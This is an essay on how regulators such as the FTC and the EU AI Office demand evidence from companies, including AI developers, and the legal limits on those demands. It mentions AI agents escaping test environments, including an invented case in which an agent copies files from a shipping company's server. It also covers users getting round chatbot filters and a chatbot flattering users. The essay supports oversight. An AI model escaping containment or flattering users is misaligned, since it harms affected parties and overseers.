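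Bank regulators can also examine companies that perform certain services for banks. Federal Reserve examiners used this power in 2019 to visit an Amazon cloud facility in Virginia. Regulators could conceivably visit an AI developer in the same way, but the power would cover only its services to banks. The regulator of American credit unions has no such power over their suppliers.

In Britain, section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority commission a report from a "skilled person", usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm. The regulator sets the questions and either approves the expert or appoints one directly. The regulated firm must cooperate and pay for the report. This suits AI because a supervisor without engineers can still have an expert examine a model for weeks. The European Commission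 can appoint experts to test a model under the AI Act, but those experts have no comparable right to work inside the developer's offices.

One weakness of the arrangement is that a consulting firm reviewing a bank may hope to sell services to that bank or its competitors later. Regulators approve the expert, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. They publish the number and broad subjects of the reports they commission, but usually not the reports themselves, so outsiders cannot tell how many have examined AI.

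### Does standing supervision find more than one-off requests?

Standing supervision is clearly better than one-off requests for counting incidents. A single letter could not have given NHTSA thousands of comparable crash reports a year from 106 companies. A long relationship also helps regulators follow up. For example, Tesla's answer in one phase of an investigation led NHTSA to ask for the radar files in the next.

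It is much less clear that standing supervision finds what firms would rather hide. When NHTSA opened its investigation of Cruise in October 2023, it cited four incidents involving pedestrians, two of which it knew about only from social media. The agency's reporting order covers crashes, so a company need not report a car that speeds past a school or blocks an ambulance without hitting anything. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the agency began reviewing Tesla's robotaxis after a member of the public sent it links to three videos. According to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*, the Transportation Department told developers in July 2026 to stop their cars from interfering with emergency crews, a problem that would mostly not appear in crash reports.

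Two banking cases are stronger counter-evidence, although neither involved AI. The OCC had resident examiners at Wells Fargo while employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The agency later admitted that in 2010 it had known of 700 whistleblower complaints about the bank's sales practices and had not followed them up properly. The *Los Angeles Times* brought the practices to public attention in 2013. From 2017, automated software at Starling Bank in Britain checked customers against only a fraction of the sanctions list. The bank discovered the fault itself in January 2023, after more than five years under the FCA's supervision.

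Familiarity can also make officials less suspicious. After a tense call in mid-October 2023, a Cruise executive told colleagues that regulators relied on the company more than it had expected. Cruise preferred informal briefings, and its notes for a meeting with NHTSA called a formal investigation a "punitive" way to gather information. The company had called its regulators within hours of the crash. In 2026, NHTSA cited such calls as a reason to stop requiring one-day reports, but Cruise's account had been incomplete even though it called promptly.

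One-off requests and continuous reporting are hard to compare fairly, because regulators send the most requests to firms they already supervise and keep many findings secret. Still, the Cruise case suggests that the type of evidence matters more than whether a regulator asks once or continuously. Cruise left out of two compulsory reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian, although the car's cameras had recorded it. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents also produces an account written by the developer. If a model broke out of a test, the equivalent of Cruise's video would be the original logs of what the model did, and the AI Office would have to ask for them.

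## How does an overseer ask for something it does not know exists?

An overseer can get a document without knowing it exists by asking for a category of documents, demanding a list of what the company holds, or learning from other people what to look for. It can then use what it learns to write a more exact request. Each method has weaknesses, so overseers usually combine several, as the FTC did in a 2023 demand to OpenAI, much of which leaked to the press.

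### Too narrow or too broad

Suppose a regulator reads that a bug in a chatbot exposed some users' data on 20 March. If it asks how many users that bug affected, the company can answer correctly without mentioning a worse bug in April. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the results of companies' internal evaluations among the things that outsiders often lack. A regulator can guess that a company keeps such results, but not that a particular evaluation in May went badly.

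If the regulator asks for everything about security instead, it may get more than it can read. The law firm that examined Cruise's dealings with officials reviewed more than 205,000 documents. At a minute each, reading that many would take the 36 people who evaluate models at the EU's AI Office over two weeks, with no time for any other company. Some companies exploit this by "document dumping", or hiding useful pages among useless ones. Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure* argues that American administrative law has much the same effect even without deliberate dumping, because it gives people an incentive to send agencies too much information. A broad demand also takes longer to answer, and a court is more likely to call it a fishing expedition.

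An overseer can try to explain exactly what it needs and why, but that takes knowledge too. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) studied court disputes over AI and other automated systems and found a "Catch-22" in which the side that wants evidence has to justify its request with facts that only the other side has. They counted 24 proceedings in which someone sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA samples, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21.

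Unlike those litigants, many regulators can demand documents without first persuading a judge. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds a similar problem in the rules for advanced AI, where officials can compel detailed information only if they already know what to request and from whom. The 2025 Senate bill by Hawley and Blumenthal would have let officials demand a developer's code and weights, but a company could have run a powerful model in-house for years without giving them any reason to ask.

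Officials who oversee older industries know roughly which records to expect. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that drug inspectors can demand access to a factory because governments decided long ago what drug makers must do there. Governments have not settled what AI companies must do, so an AI overseer has less to guide its questions.

### Records that must exist, and must survive

The law can specify in advance which records a company must keep, so that the overseer can ask for them by name. The AI Act's technical file and the GDPR's impact assessment work this way, and China makes companies submit a fixed set of documents and test results before launch. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) suggests other records that governments could require without waiting for proof of a particular harm, including internal risk assessments, security measures, procedures for shutting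 a system down, and the location and use of the developer's computing clusters. A missing or late record can itself be useful to the overseer, as in Italy's case against OpenAI.

An official can check that a company has completed every step on a list without judging how well it did them, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that the steps make AI safer only if the regulator predicted the right ones. The AI Act's list, for example, has no entry for a model that breaks out of its test environment.

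Written records also go out of date. Kwon and Casper imagine an in-house model that a company assesses in January. Every day in February, staff train it further and connect it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, but the company has nothing new to report if it considers each change too small to matter. No one routinely compares the paperwork with the system, either. On copyright, for example, the AI Office relies on developers' own accounts of how they filter their training data, and *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) finds no continuous check that the filters are in place.

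Companies make many useful records, such as chat messages and logs, that no law requires, and may delete them at any time. A retention order can protect these records before the overseer knows what they contain. It can cover whole categories because the company only has to keep the material, not search it or hand it over. This is why the European Commission's order to X about its recommender system was useful.

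Cen and colleagues describe what happens with and without such an order. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI, a court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's output logs, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI appealed, saying that this invaded its users' privacy, which is a real drawback of a broad order. In Canada, a visa applicant went to court over software that put applicants' details into spreadsheets for immigration officers. The spreadsheets no longer existed because officials deleted them every day.

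After an AI incident, a retention order should also name the exact version of the model. Developers update and retire models, and a test of the next version may not reproduce what went wrong. The main drawback is that the company learns from the order that officials are interested. The AI Office cannot issue retention orders for models.

### Finding out what the company has

In an inventory request, the overseer asks for lists first and their contents later. An organisation chart shows which team ran the safety tests and who was in charge of it. A list of tests, with a date and a one-line description for each, lets the overseer choose which to read in full. A data dictionary defines each field in a database, and can reveal what the company expected to record. For example, if its incident database has a field for agents that left their test environment, someone at the company expected this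 to happen more than once.

An overseer can first ask for a list, then choose what to examine from it. American bank examiners already choose models to review this way. Lists are short, so a company has little reason to complain that they are a burden. If an AI developer has no list, the overseer needs the power to make it write one, as Ofcom can under the UK's Online Safety Act.

The company still decides what goes on the list. A researcher's quick experiment may not count as a "test" unless the request defines the word broadly. In-house AI is especially hard to list because staff can copy one system into several variants for different jobs, none of which needs a release date or version number. An overseer can partly protect itself by also asking how the company compiled the list and which teams it consulted.

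Interviews with engineers can fill some of the gaps, because engineers know the project nicknames, the dashboards and the chat channels where people report problems. An interviewer who asks what an engineer checks first when an agent behaves strangely may learn of a log that no lawyer would have thought to mention. Cen and colleagues count expertise among the seven advantages that AI companies have over their opponents in court, partly because a party without it struggles to write targeted requests. An interviewer who lacks that expertise can ask the engineer what a term means.

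The most senior person is often not the best witness. In October 2026 the FTC demanded testimony from executives, who can explain why a company released a model but may have little idea which logs it keeps. Engineers may know but be afraid to say, particularly with the company's lawyer in the room.

### Learning from outsiders

People outside the company often notice a problem before the overseer does. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists four channels for reporting problems under the AI Act: alerts from the scientific panel, reports from whistleblowers, complaints from the public, and complaints from companies that build on someone else's model. For example, a bank that notices its chatbot giving odd advice after an update can tell the overseer the date, and the overseer can then ask the developer for its tests of that update. If researchers reproduce a fault, the overseer can ask when the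 company first saw it.

Other regulators and courts may also have obtained some of the information an overseer needs. For its study of AI partnerships, the FTC asked companies for everything they had already given to other governments.

An earlier disclosure can help someone argue for a later one, as a DNA case in New Jersey shows. The defendant wanted the source code of TrueAllele, and a court in another case had already ordered the release of the code for FST, a similar program. An audit had found that FST left out some weakly informative parts of the DNA, which could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty, and that choice was not apparent from FST's documentation. The defendant could therefore show what a program's description might hide, and the New Jersey court granted access to TrueAllele's code.

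All of these sources work badly for AI that a company uses only in-house, because it has no customers and outside researchers cannot test it. Incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, and Kwon and Casper object that they leave out the normal operations that led up to the failure. That leaves whistleblowers, who have to recognise a problem, realise that it matters legally and risk their careers. California's SB 53 protects employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, but Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's RAISE Act, so whistleblowers there may have to rely on older, more general laws.

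### Searching the files

Even when an overseer knows what subject it is asking about, somebody has to find the relevant messages among millions of others. The company and the overseer usually agree on whose files the company will search (lawyers call these people "custodians"), for which dates and with which words. In 2023, the EU's General Court accepted the use of search terms when Meta challenged a demand from the European Commission.

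The *New York Times* case shows how laborious this can be. OpenAI first gave lawyers for the *Times* and the *Daily News* two virtual machines, computers they could operate remotely, to search its training data for their articles. The *Times* had spent more than 150 hours on the work when the programs and results on one machine disappeared, and each side blamed the other. The newspapers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny a list of facts that, by OpenAI's count, came to nearly 500 million requests. The court seems to have settled on a simpler method, in which OpenAI will search the data itself for the newspapers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles.

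The search for addresses misses copies on other websites, and the search for six-word sequences misses paraphrases and shorter quotations. Still, the newspapers knew the exact text they were looking for, an advantage that a safety regulator lacks. An overseer that searches engineers' messages for "escape" will find nothing if the engineers wrote "egress" or used a code name. The company knows which words would work and has little reason to volunteer them. The overseer should first learn the company's vocabulary from an inventory or an interview. It can also ask how many documents each term finds, and read a random sample of the documents that no term matched.

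The two sides can also negotiate over the type of evidence. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. For example, a company that refuses to hand over its source code might offer internal test results or let an expert test the system under supervision. Agreeing on a substitute is easier if the overseer says what it needs to find out, because it can then judge whether the substitute would answer the question. But a company is likely to offer whatever reveals least, and an overseer with no technical staff may accept it.

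### Asking in rounds, and asking everyone

Most of these methods produce information that the overseer can use only in another request. The overseer can therefore ask in rounds, starting with broad questions that need short answers and then demanding particular documents. In 2026 the AI Office appears to have asked OpenAI and Anthropic general security questions before it asked them about specific incidents.

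Asking in rounds takes time. OpenAI took 45 days to answer each of the Italian authority's two requests. At that speed, three rounds would take 135 days, plus the time officials need to read the answers, and a developer might release several new models in the meantime. The company can also tell from each round what the overseer is likely to ask for next. A retention order at the start reduces the risk that the company will delete that material, and officials can save time by setting short deadlines for lists and longer ones for documents.

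An overseer can also ask several companies the same questions and compare their answers. If six developers describe tests of whether a model can hide its abilities and a seventh describes none, the overseer can ask the seventh whether it ran any. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* proposes that courts also be able to compare a defendant's documentation with that of its peers, to encourage better practice across the industry.

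This may also break the collective silence that Coglianese and colleagues describe. If all the developers that know of a shared fault must answer the same question separately, and can be fined for lying, one honest answer exposes any that lied.

Comparing companies' answers works less well when they use the same term, such as "safety test", for different things. It also cannot reveal a problem that none of them has looked for. If all the developers give the same reassuring answer, they may be right, or none of them may have checked.

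### The FTC's 2023 demand to OpenAI

On 13 July 2023 *The Washington Post* published a redacted copy of a civil investigative demand that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. The leak gave outsiders a rare look at how an agency questions an AI developer. Mintz's *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI* (2023) counts 49 written questions and 17 classes of documents. All concerned two suspected breaches: unfair or deceptive handling of personal data, and unfair or deceptive practices that risked harming consumers, including by damaging their reputations.

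The drafters of the FTC's demand had plenty of information about OpenAI. The company had announced the ChatGPT bug of 20 March 2023 and published a "system card" describing the known risks of its GPT-4 model. On 30 March a campaign group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), had sent the FTC a complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), that listed OpenAI's commercial products. Authorities in Italy, Canada, France, Australia and Spain had already opened inquiries, according to CIO Dive. Rothwell Figg's *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI* also mentions a supplement that CAIDP filed on 10 July, but it probably came too late to affect the demand, which was in the newspaper three days later.

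| Part of the demand | What the drafters must have known | What it covers that they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions: "Large Language Models" and products that rely on them | OpenAI sold several products that ran on the same models | Products and versions that the FTC had never heard of |
| Time period: from mid-2020 | Roughly when OpenAI began selling access to its models | Decisions from long before ChatGPT |
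| Question about the March 2023 bug | The date and type of data, from OpenAI's announcement | How many users it affected and what OpenAI did about it |
| Question about any other "incident, outage, bug" or vulnerability | Only that software has flaws | Incidents that OpenAI had not announced |
| Question about complaints of "safety challenges" | The risks in the GPT-4 system card | How often each one had led to a complaint |
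| Question about safety checks before release | OpenAI said that it assessed its models | Checks that the FTC could not have named |
| Documents: organisation charts and contracts | OpenAI had departments and business partners | Whom to question next |
| Documents: research on what consumers understood | OpenAI advertised to the public | Whether OpenAI knew that people misunderstood its products |

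How a demand defines its terms affects what the company must hand over. According to Alston & Bird, a law firm, the FTC defined "Large Language Model" in a part of the demand that the press did not publish. The question about training data concerned each product that OpenAI had made available, so it probably did not cover unreleased models. That omission would have seemed minor in 2023, but in the summer of 2026 it was unreleased models that broke into other organisations' systems.

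The starting date makes sense because OpenAI first let outside businesses use its GPT-3 model through an API in June 2020, more than two years before it launched ChatGPT. A demand that began with ChatGPT's launch would have missed most of the company's choices about training data.

The FTC came closest to asking for something it did not know existed with its catch-all question to OpenAI about incidents. The question followed one about a known bug, which made it hard for OpenAI to argue that such incidents were irrelevant. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI facing FTC investigation over potentially deceptive business practices* (2023) quotes the wording, which also covered other data security vulnerabilities. The FTC still had to rely on OpenAI to decide what counted as a vulnerability. In 2026 the AI Office used the same approach when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every time a model had breached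 containment.

The drafters took the phrase "safety challenges" from OpenAI's system card. ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* lists what the phrase covered, including invented facts, hateful content, weapons, hacking and users who rely on the chatbot too much. Because the terms were OpenAI's own, the company could not plausibly claim not to understand them. But the question would also have missed any risk that OpenAI had left out of the card.

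Later demands use new terms because investigators can easily name a problem once the company has had to admit it. In June 2026, New York's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena on behalf of 42 states that asked about "sycophancy", a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear (eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). The problem was well known by then because OpenAI had withdrawn an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025.

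The FTC's document requests supported its written questions. It asked for every advertisement and public statement about what OpenAI's products could do, along with what the company had said about their limitations (Frankfurt Kurnit). It could have found most of this online. The internal research it requested was more useful, because a company that knew its customers were misreading its claims is in a worse position than one that never checked. Investigators could use the organisation charts to choose whose files to search.

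Critics thought the FTC had asked for too much. In a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2023) published, Senator Ted Cruz objected to questions about the languages and kinds of content in the training data, and about users who had got round ChatGPT's filters. He also asked whether the FTC had any evidence, before it sent the demand, that OpenAI had broken the law. The statute does not require such evidence, only a reason to believe that the recipient may have information relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice. Cruz's concern about users is harder to answer, because people who type into a chatbot do not expect the company to report them to a federal agency.

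ArentFox Schiff suggests that the FTC also wanted to learn about a new technology from the company that knew most about it. That would explain the breadth of the FTC's questions, and it seems a sensible way for an agency to start. The FTC has not published OpenAI's answers, so outsiders cannot tell which of the 49 questions produced useful information.

### An illustration: three rounds after a security incident

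In this invented example, a developer reports that one of its AI agents left a test environment on 3 May and copied files from a shipping company's server. The overseer has a one-page incident report and has received a phone call from the shipping company. The same day, it orders the developer to keep the model version, the logs of what the agent did, staff messages and all incident records since January.

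| Round | What the overseer can already name | What it demands | What the answers let it name next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists, due in 10 days | The date, the victim and the agent | Every incident record since January, with its label and who closed it; test environments with internet access; logging systems and how long each keeps data; a chart of the testing and security teams; a glossary of internal terms | Particular incidents, people, systems and search terms |
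| 2. Records, due in 30 days | Four suspicious incidents and six members of staff | Complete logs for those incidents and for 3 May; the six people's messages, searched with the company's own terms; the risk assessment from before the test | Decisions, who made them, and records that should exist but don't |
| 3. People and tests, over 30 days | A decision and the two people who disagreed about it | Interviews with both; an explanation of missing records; access to the same version of the model; one question to every other developer that uses the same test software | The duty that the company may have broken, and whether other companies have the same fault |

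Suppose the first list has 60 entries. One, from 11 March, is labelled "egress anomaly" and was closed after 20 minutes. The overseer could not have asked about it on 3 May, because it knew neither the phrase nor the date. The overseer picks this incident for the second round, and the logs show that the agent had reached the internet that day too. The messages show that an engineer asked for the connection to be cut and a manager put it off until after a product launch. In the third round, the overseer interviews both and asks other developers whether their test software has the same open connection.

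The three deadlines add up to 70 days. Officials could shorten this by interviewing the engineer early, but they would not know which engineer to choose until they had the first list.

The sketch works only because somebody at the company opened a record on 11 March. If nobody had noticed the first escape, even an honest and complete list would have left it out. The overseer would then have had to demand the network logs for the whole test environment and have its own experts search them. Companies can miss such escapes, as OpenAI did for a week after its models broke into Hugging Face.

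## What may a company refuse to hand over?

A company can rarely refuse a whole request, but it can often refuse part of one. It can withhold confidential advice from its lawyers, and in the EU it need not answer a question if doing so would mean admitting a breach. Courts in Europe and the United States can reject a demand that is too vague or too broad, though they rarely do. Trade secrets make up much of what an AI developer holds, but they are a weak ground for refusal because the law usually protects them by requiring officials to keep them secret.

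Some companies refuse by denying that the law covers them, as Clearview and 4chan did, and OpenAI and Anthropic could still argue that the AI Act exempts research and testing. A company that accepts the overseer's authority has narrower grounds:

| Ground | What the company has to show | How far it usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or unnecessary | EU: the overseer did not explain its purpose, or could not reasonably expect the material to help. US: the demand is irrelevant, too vague or seriously disruptive | Some narrowing, seldom a full refusal |
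| Retaliation or burden on speech (US) | Officials acted because of what it said, or the demand deters people from associating with it | Has stopped demands to advocacy groups |
| Self-incrimination | The answer would admit a breach (EU companies) or expose a person to punishment | Excuses some answers, but not existing company documents |
| Legal privilege | The document is a confidential exchange with a lawyer about legal advice | Full protection for the exchange, none for the facts |
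| Trade secrets | The information is secret and valuable | Limits who else may see it |

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a request under the AI Act, so these tests come mostly from competition and consumer-protection cases.

### Explaining a request in the EU

In 2011 the European Commission suspected cement makers of restricting trade and coordinating prices, and sent HeidelbergCement and its competitors a long questionnaire. The questionnaire covered transactions in 12 countries over ten years, according to White & Case's *Highest EU court strikes down vague and ambiguous information requests*. The EU's highest court annulled the request in *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016). The Commission has to state the purpose of a request, and Wolters Kluwer's *Limits on EU information requests in competition investigations* reports that the Court found its explanation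 "excessively succinct, vague and generic". The companies could not tell what the Commission suspected, so they could not judge whether it needed the answers.

The Court did not find that the questionnaire asked for too much. Clifford Chance's *EC competition law requests for information after the CJEU Cement judgments* (2016) interprets the ruling as requiring fuller explanations for more burdensome requests. A regulator could therefore comply by sending the same questions again with a better explanation. The Commission had no reason to do so, because it had closed the cement investigation for lack of evidence in July 2015, eight months before the judgment.

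Meta's case shows that a well-explained request can cover a lot. In March 2019 the Commission asked the company, then called Facebook, for categories of internal documents. It expected many but received a handful, according to Alessi's *T-451/20* (2026). The Commission then demanded every document from certain managers that contained particular search terms. After months of negotiation it cut the number of managers from 58 to 3, and in May 2020 it issued new orders. The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission* (2023) reports that Meta risked a fine of €8 million a day, and that the search terms included "big question", "for free" and "shut down".

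Meta argued that such common words would catch large numbers of irrelevant and private documents. The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, rejected the challenge in May 2023. It asked whether the Commission could reasonably have supposed, when it sent the request, that the material might help it decide whether the suspected breach had happened. The Commission did not have to justify each search term, and it did not matter that many of the documents would turn out to be useless. The Court reviewed only the terms that Meta had specifically challenged, so a company has to contest each term it objects to. If the Court had found one too vague, Meta would still have had to search for the rest.

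Meta did win extra protection for its staff's private papers. While the case was pending, the court's president ordered a virtual data room for documents that had nothing to do with Meta's business and contained sensitive personal information. Officials read them with Meta's lawyers present, and the lawyers could comment before anything went into the case file. Meta wanted the same protection for business documents that also contained personal details, but the court refused.

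Meta appealed, and in February 2026 Advocate General Rantos, who advises the Court of Justice, proposed that it dismiss the appeals. He says that necessity cannot depend on numbers alone and that the Commission has some discretion over how it investigates (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms*, 2026). The judges do not have to follow his advice and appear not to have ruled by early December. Meta gained little time by suing, because the president refused to suspend the orders. It had handed over almost a million documents by then.

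### "Necessary" and "strictly necessary" in the AI Act

Any additional information that the Commission requests from a model provider under Article 91 of the AI Act must be "necessary" to assess compliance. This test is easier for the Commission to meet than the one in the Meta case, which depended on a suspected breach. But a court could not judge whether a question was necessary without knowing its purpose, so the lesson of *HeidelbergCement* should apply here too. If the AI Office sent a provider 200 questions with one sentence about "compliance with the Act", the provider would have a good objection. A request that named the duty to assess large-scale risks and linked the questions to a known escape would be much harder to resist. To test a model under Article 92, the Commission must give its reasons as well as its purpose.

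Article 78 has stricter wording, under which authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risks of AI systems and for using their powers under the Act. A provider could argue that this rules out material that only *might* help, which was enough in the Meta case. When the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every time a model had breached containment, either company might have replied that information about a brief escape with no consequences was not strictly necessary to any assessment. The AI Office would answer that it cannot know which escapes were harmless until it has seen the list. That answer ought to succeed, because the court in the Meta case judged the request by what the Commission could reasonably suppose when sending it.

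The phrase may matter more for access to a model. If testers could answer their question through an API, a provider could argue that the testers do not strictly need the weights. CCIA Europe has already called the Commission's rules on model access disproportionate.

The Act does not specify when a provider can take such an objection to court. In competition cases, companies can challenge a binding decision immediately, but not a simple request, which they are free to ignore. Because a provider can be fined for ignoring an Article 91 request, it has a good argument that courts should treat the request like a binding decision. If judges disagreed, the provider would have to refuse the request, wait for a fine and challenge the fine.

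### "Official curiosity" in the United States

American courts ask agencies for less justification. In *Oklahoma Press* (1946), newspaper publishers refused to show the Labor Department their records on wages and hours, partly because they said the demand infringed the freedom of the press. The Supreme Court held that the department needed no evidence of a breach, but that Congress had to have authorised the investigation, the documents had to be relevant, and the demand could not be excessive for its purpose.

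In *Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate just because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law. The FTC had told salt producers to stop fixing prices and then required reports to check that they had. The Court said the FTC could require these reports even out of "nothing more than official curiosity", provided that it had authority to ask, the demand was not too indefinite and the information was reasonably relevant.

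In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), oil companies resisted subpoenas about their natural gas reserves. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the recipient must prove that compliance would "unduly disrupt or seriously hinder" its normal business. Companies as large as OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly show that answering the FTC's October 2026 demands would meet that standard, though a start-up with 20 employees might.

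Companies have had more success resisting demands that the agency failed to explain. In 2017 the same appeals court refused to enforce a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau demand to an organisation that accredits for-profit colleges, because the bureau had said only that it was looking into unlawful practices connected with accreditation. That gave the organisation almost no information about the investigation. The FTC broke a similar rule in 2025, in a case that also raised questions about the agency's motives.

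### Demands as retaliation

Media Matters, a non-profit that monitors American media, reported in November 2023 that big companies' advertisements were appearing next to antisemitic posts on X. Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and X sued. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri also demanded documents from Media Matters, until federal courts blocked them. In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand for 20 categories of information, including how it judged news sources. The FTC did not state the suspected conduct or the law involved, though the statute requires both.

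A recipient claiming First Amendment retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that officials did something serious enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that they did it because of the speech. In August 2025, a district judge found that Media Matters would probably succeed and blocked the demand. In *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), two of three D.C. Circuit judges refused to lift the block. They relied on hostile remarks by people Ferguson had hired and on his own statement, before he became chair, that he would investigate advertiser boycotts. They also accepted the demand's breadth and lack of explanation as evidence that its official purpose was a pretext.

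Judge Walker dissented, pointing out that the FTC had sent 17 demands in an inquiry into whether advertisers had illegally coordinated their boycotts. The article had appeared a year and a half earlier and did not mention the FTC. His alternative explanation was reasonable, but the FTC had not put it in the demand and added an explanation only after Media Matters sued.

The case ended without a final ruling. *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2025, since updated) records that the FTC withdrew the demand on 16 April 2026, saying that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. In May the FTC agreed never to send Media Matters a substantially similar demand. Media Matters (2026) called this a "complete and total victory". It was a victory for Media Matters, but the appeal court's decision is a limited precedent for anyone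 else, because the judges stressed that it was preliminary and the facts unusual.

The Supreme Court has since made it easier to bring such claims early. In 2023 New Jersey's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, subpoenaed First Choice, a religious group that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. The subpoena covered 28 categories of documents and required the names, addresses and employers of most donors, although nobody had complained to his office about the group. First Choice sued, and lower courts told it to wait until a state court ordered it to comply.

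On 29 April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), renamed after Platkin's successor, held that a demand for donors' names does harm as soon as an official makes it, because donors may stay away. The Court did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful, and sent the case back to the lower courts. The law firm King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) calls the ruling a potentially powerful tool for recipients of official demands, including civil investigative demands.

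This argument is weaker for an AI developer, because a request for the logs of an escaped agent does not discourage anyone from joining or funding a cause. The closest parallel would be a demand for the names of users, such as the people who had got round ChatGPT's filters, whom Senator Cruz worried about in 2023. METR, the non-profit that the FTC drew into its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, could also make the argument if the agency asked who funds it. Anthropic has complained of disproportionate scrutiny, but it would need evidence that officials acted because of something it had said. Companies that object only to a demand's cost or breadth still normally have to wait until the FTC asks a court to enforce it. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a campaign group that won a Supreme Court case over donors' names in 2021, notes that courts rarely refuse to enforce agencies' subpoenas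 and almost never block one before the agency seeks enforcement.

### Self-incrimination

In *Orkem* (1989), the European Commission was investigating a suspected cartel in plastics and ordered a French chemical company to answer questions. The Court of Justice held that a company must supply facts and existing documents, even if they help to prove a breach, but that the Commission cannot make it admit the breach. The Court struck out questions about the aims of the suspected price-fixing and the method of sharing out sales, because Orkem could not have answered them without conceding that both existed. If the Court applied the same rule to the AI Act, the wording of a question would often decide whether a developer had to answer:

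| The AI Office asks for | Would the developer have to answer? |
|---|---|
| The dates on which models reached the internet from a test environment | Yes, these are facts |
| The name of the manager who left the connection open | Yes |
| Staff messages about the connection | Yes, they already exist |
| The reason it "failed to take adequate precautions" | Probably not, because the question assumes a breach |

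An overseer loses little by this if it asks for the records and draws its own conclusion. Buzzi Unicem, another cement maker, also raised self-incrimination in its appeal (Wahl, 2015, *Buzzi Unicem SpA v European Commission*). The Court did not need to decide the point because it annulled the Commission's request for being poorly explained.

Individuals have more protection. Consob, Italy's financial regulator, fined a man €50,000 for putting off a hearing about suspected insider trading and then declining to answer its questions. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled in *Consob* that people may stay silent if their answers could expose them to criminal punishment, or to administrative penalties severe enough to count as criminal. They may not refuse to attend a hearing or delay it. The AI Act's fines for model providers fall on the provider, so the Act alone would seldom allow an engineer to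 rely on this ruling. But an agent that breaks into someone's server may also lead to a criminal investigation under hacking laws, and then an engineer might have good reason to stay silent.

In the United States a company has no right against self-incrimination, and an employee who keeps its records must hand them over even if they incriminate him personally. He can still refuse to testify against himself, and so can the Anthropic executives whom the FTC wants to question.

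### Lawyers' advice

EU competition law protects a company's exchanges with a lawyer if they concern its defence and the lawyer is independent and qualified in the European Economic Area. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010) the Court of Justice confirmed that this excludes lawyers the company employs. The AI Act's rules on models do not deal with privilege. If the Court applied the competition rules to them, the AI Office could demand a Californian developer's emails with its own legal department and, on a strict reading, advice from an American law firm. American law protects both if the purpose was legal advice.

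Privilege does not cover facts, so a company cannot hide the date of an escape by telling its lawyer about it. It can ask a law firm to investigate the escape and then claim that the report is privileged, but American courts do not always accept this. After a data breach at Capital One, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report from a security firm, and in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand it to customers who were suing. The bank already had a contract with the same firm for this kind of work, and the judge concluded that it would have commissioned a similar report anyway. The FTC's rules make a company list the documents it withholds as privileged, so investigators learn that they exist.

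### Trade secrets

Nearly everything an AI regulator wants to see is a trade secret, including training data, unpublished test results and model weights. If companies could withhold trade secrets, regulators would learn very little. The law therefore requires companies to hand them over and officials to keep them confidential. In lawsuits, however, courts have often refused requests for source code because it was a trade secret, as they did in most of the cases about TrueAllele. The person asking in a lawsuit is an opponent and may be a competitor, whereas a regulator does not sell a rival product.

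Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act must protect trade secrets, explicitly including source code. They must also have adequate cybersecurity and delete the data when they no longer need it. But authorities can share information with each other and with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. Exceptions in EU trade-secrets law also still apply, such as the one for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. In the United States, a company can mark what it gives the FTC as confidential. If the agency disagrees, it must give at least ten days' notice before publishing the material, so the company has time to go to court.

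Trade secrecy is a better argument against a duty to publish. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, makes developers of generative AI post a summary of their training data online, including its sources, its size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued days before the law took effect, arguing that the state was taking its trade secrets without compensation and forcing it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, because xAI had described its secrets too abstractly and had not shown that its data sets or methods differed from its competitors'. xAI could still win with better evidence, but it would have to tell the court quite a lot about the data it wants to keep secret.

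### Punishment and leaks

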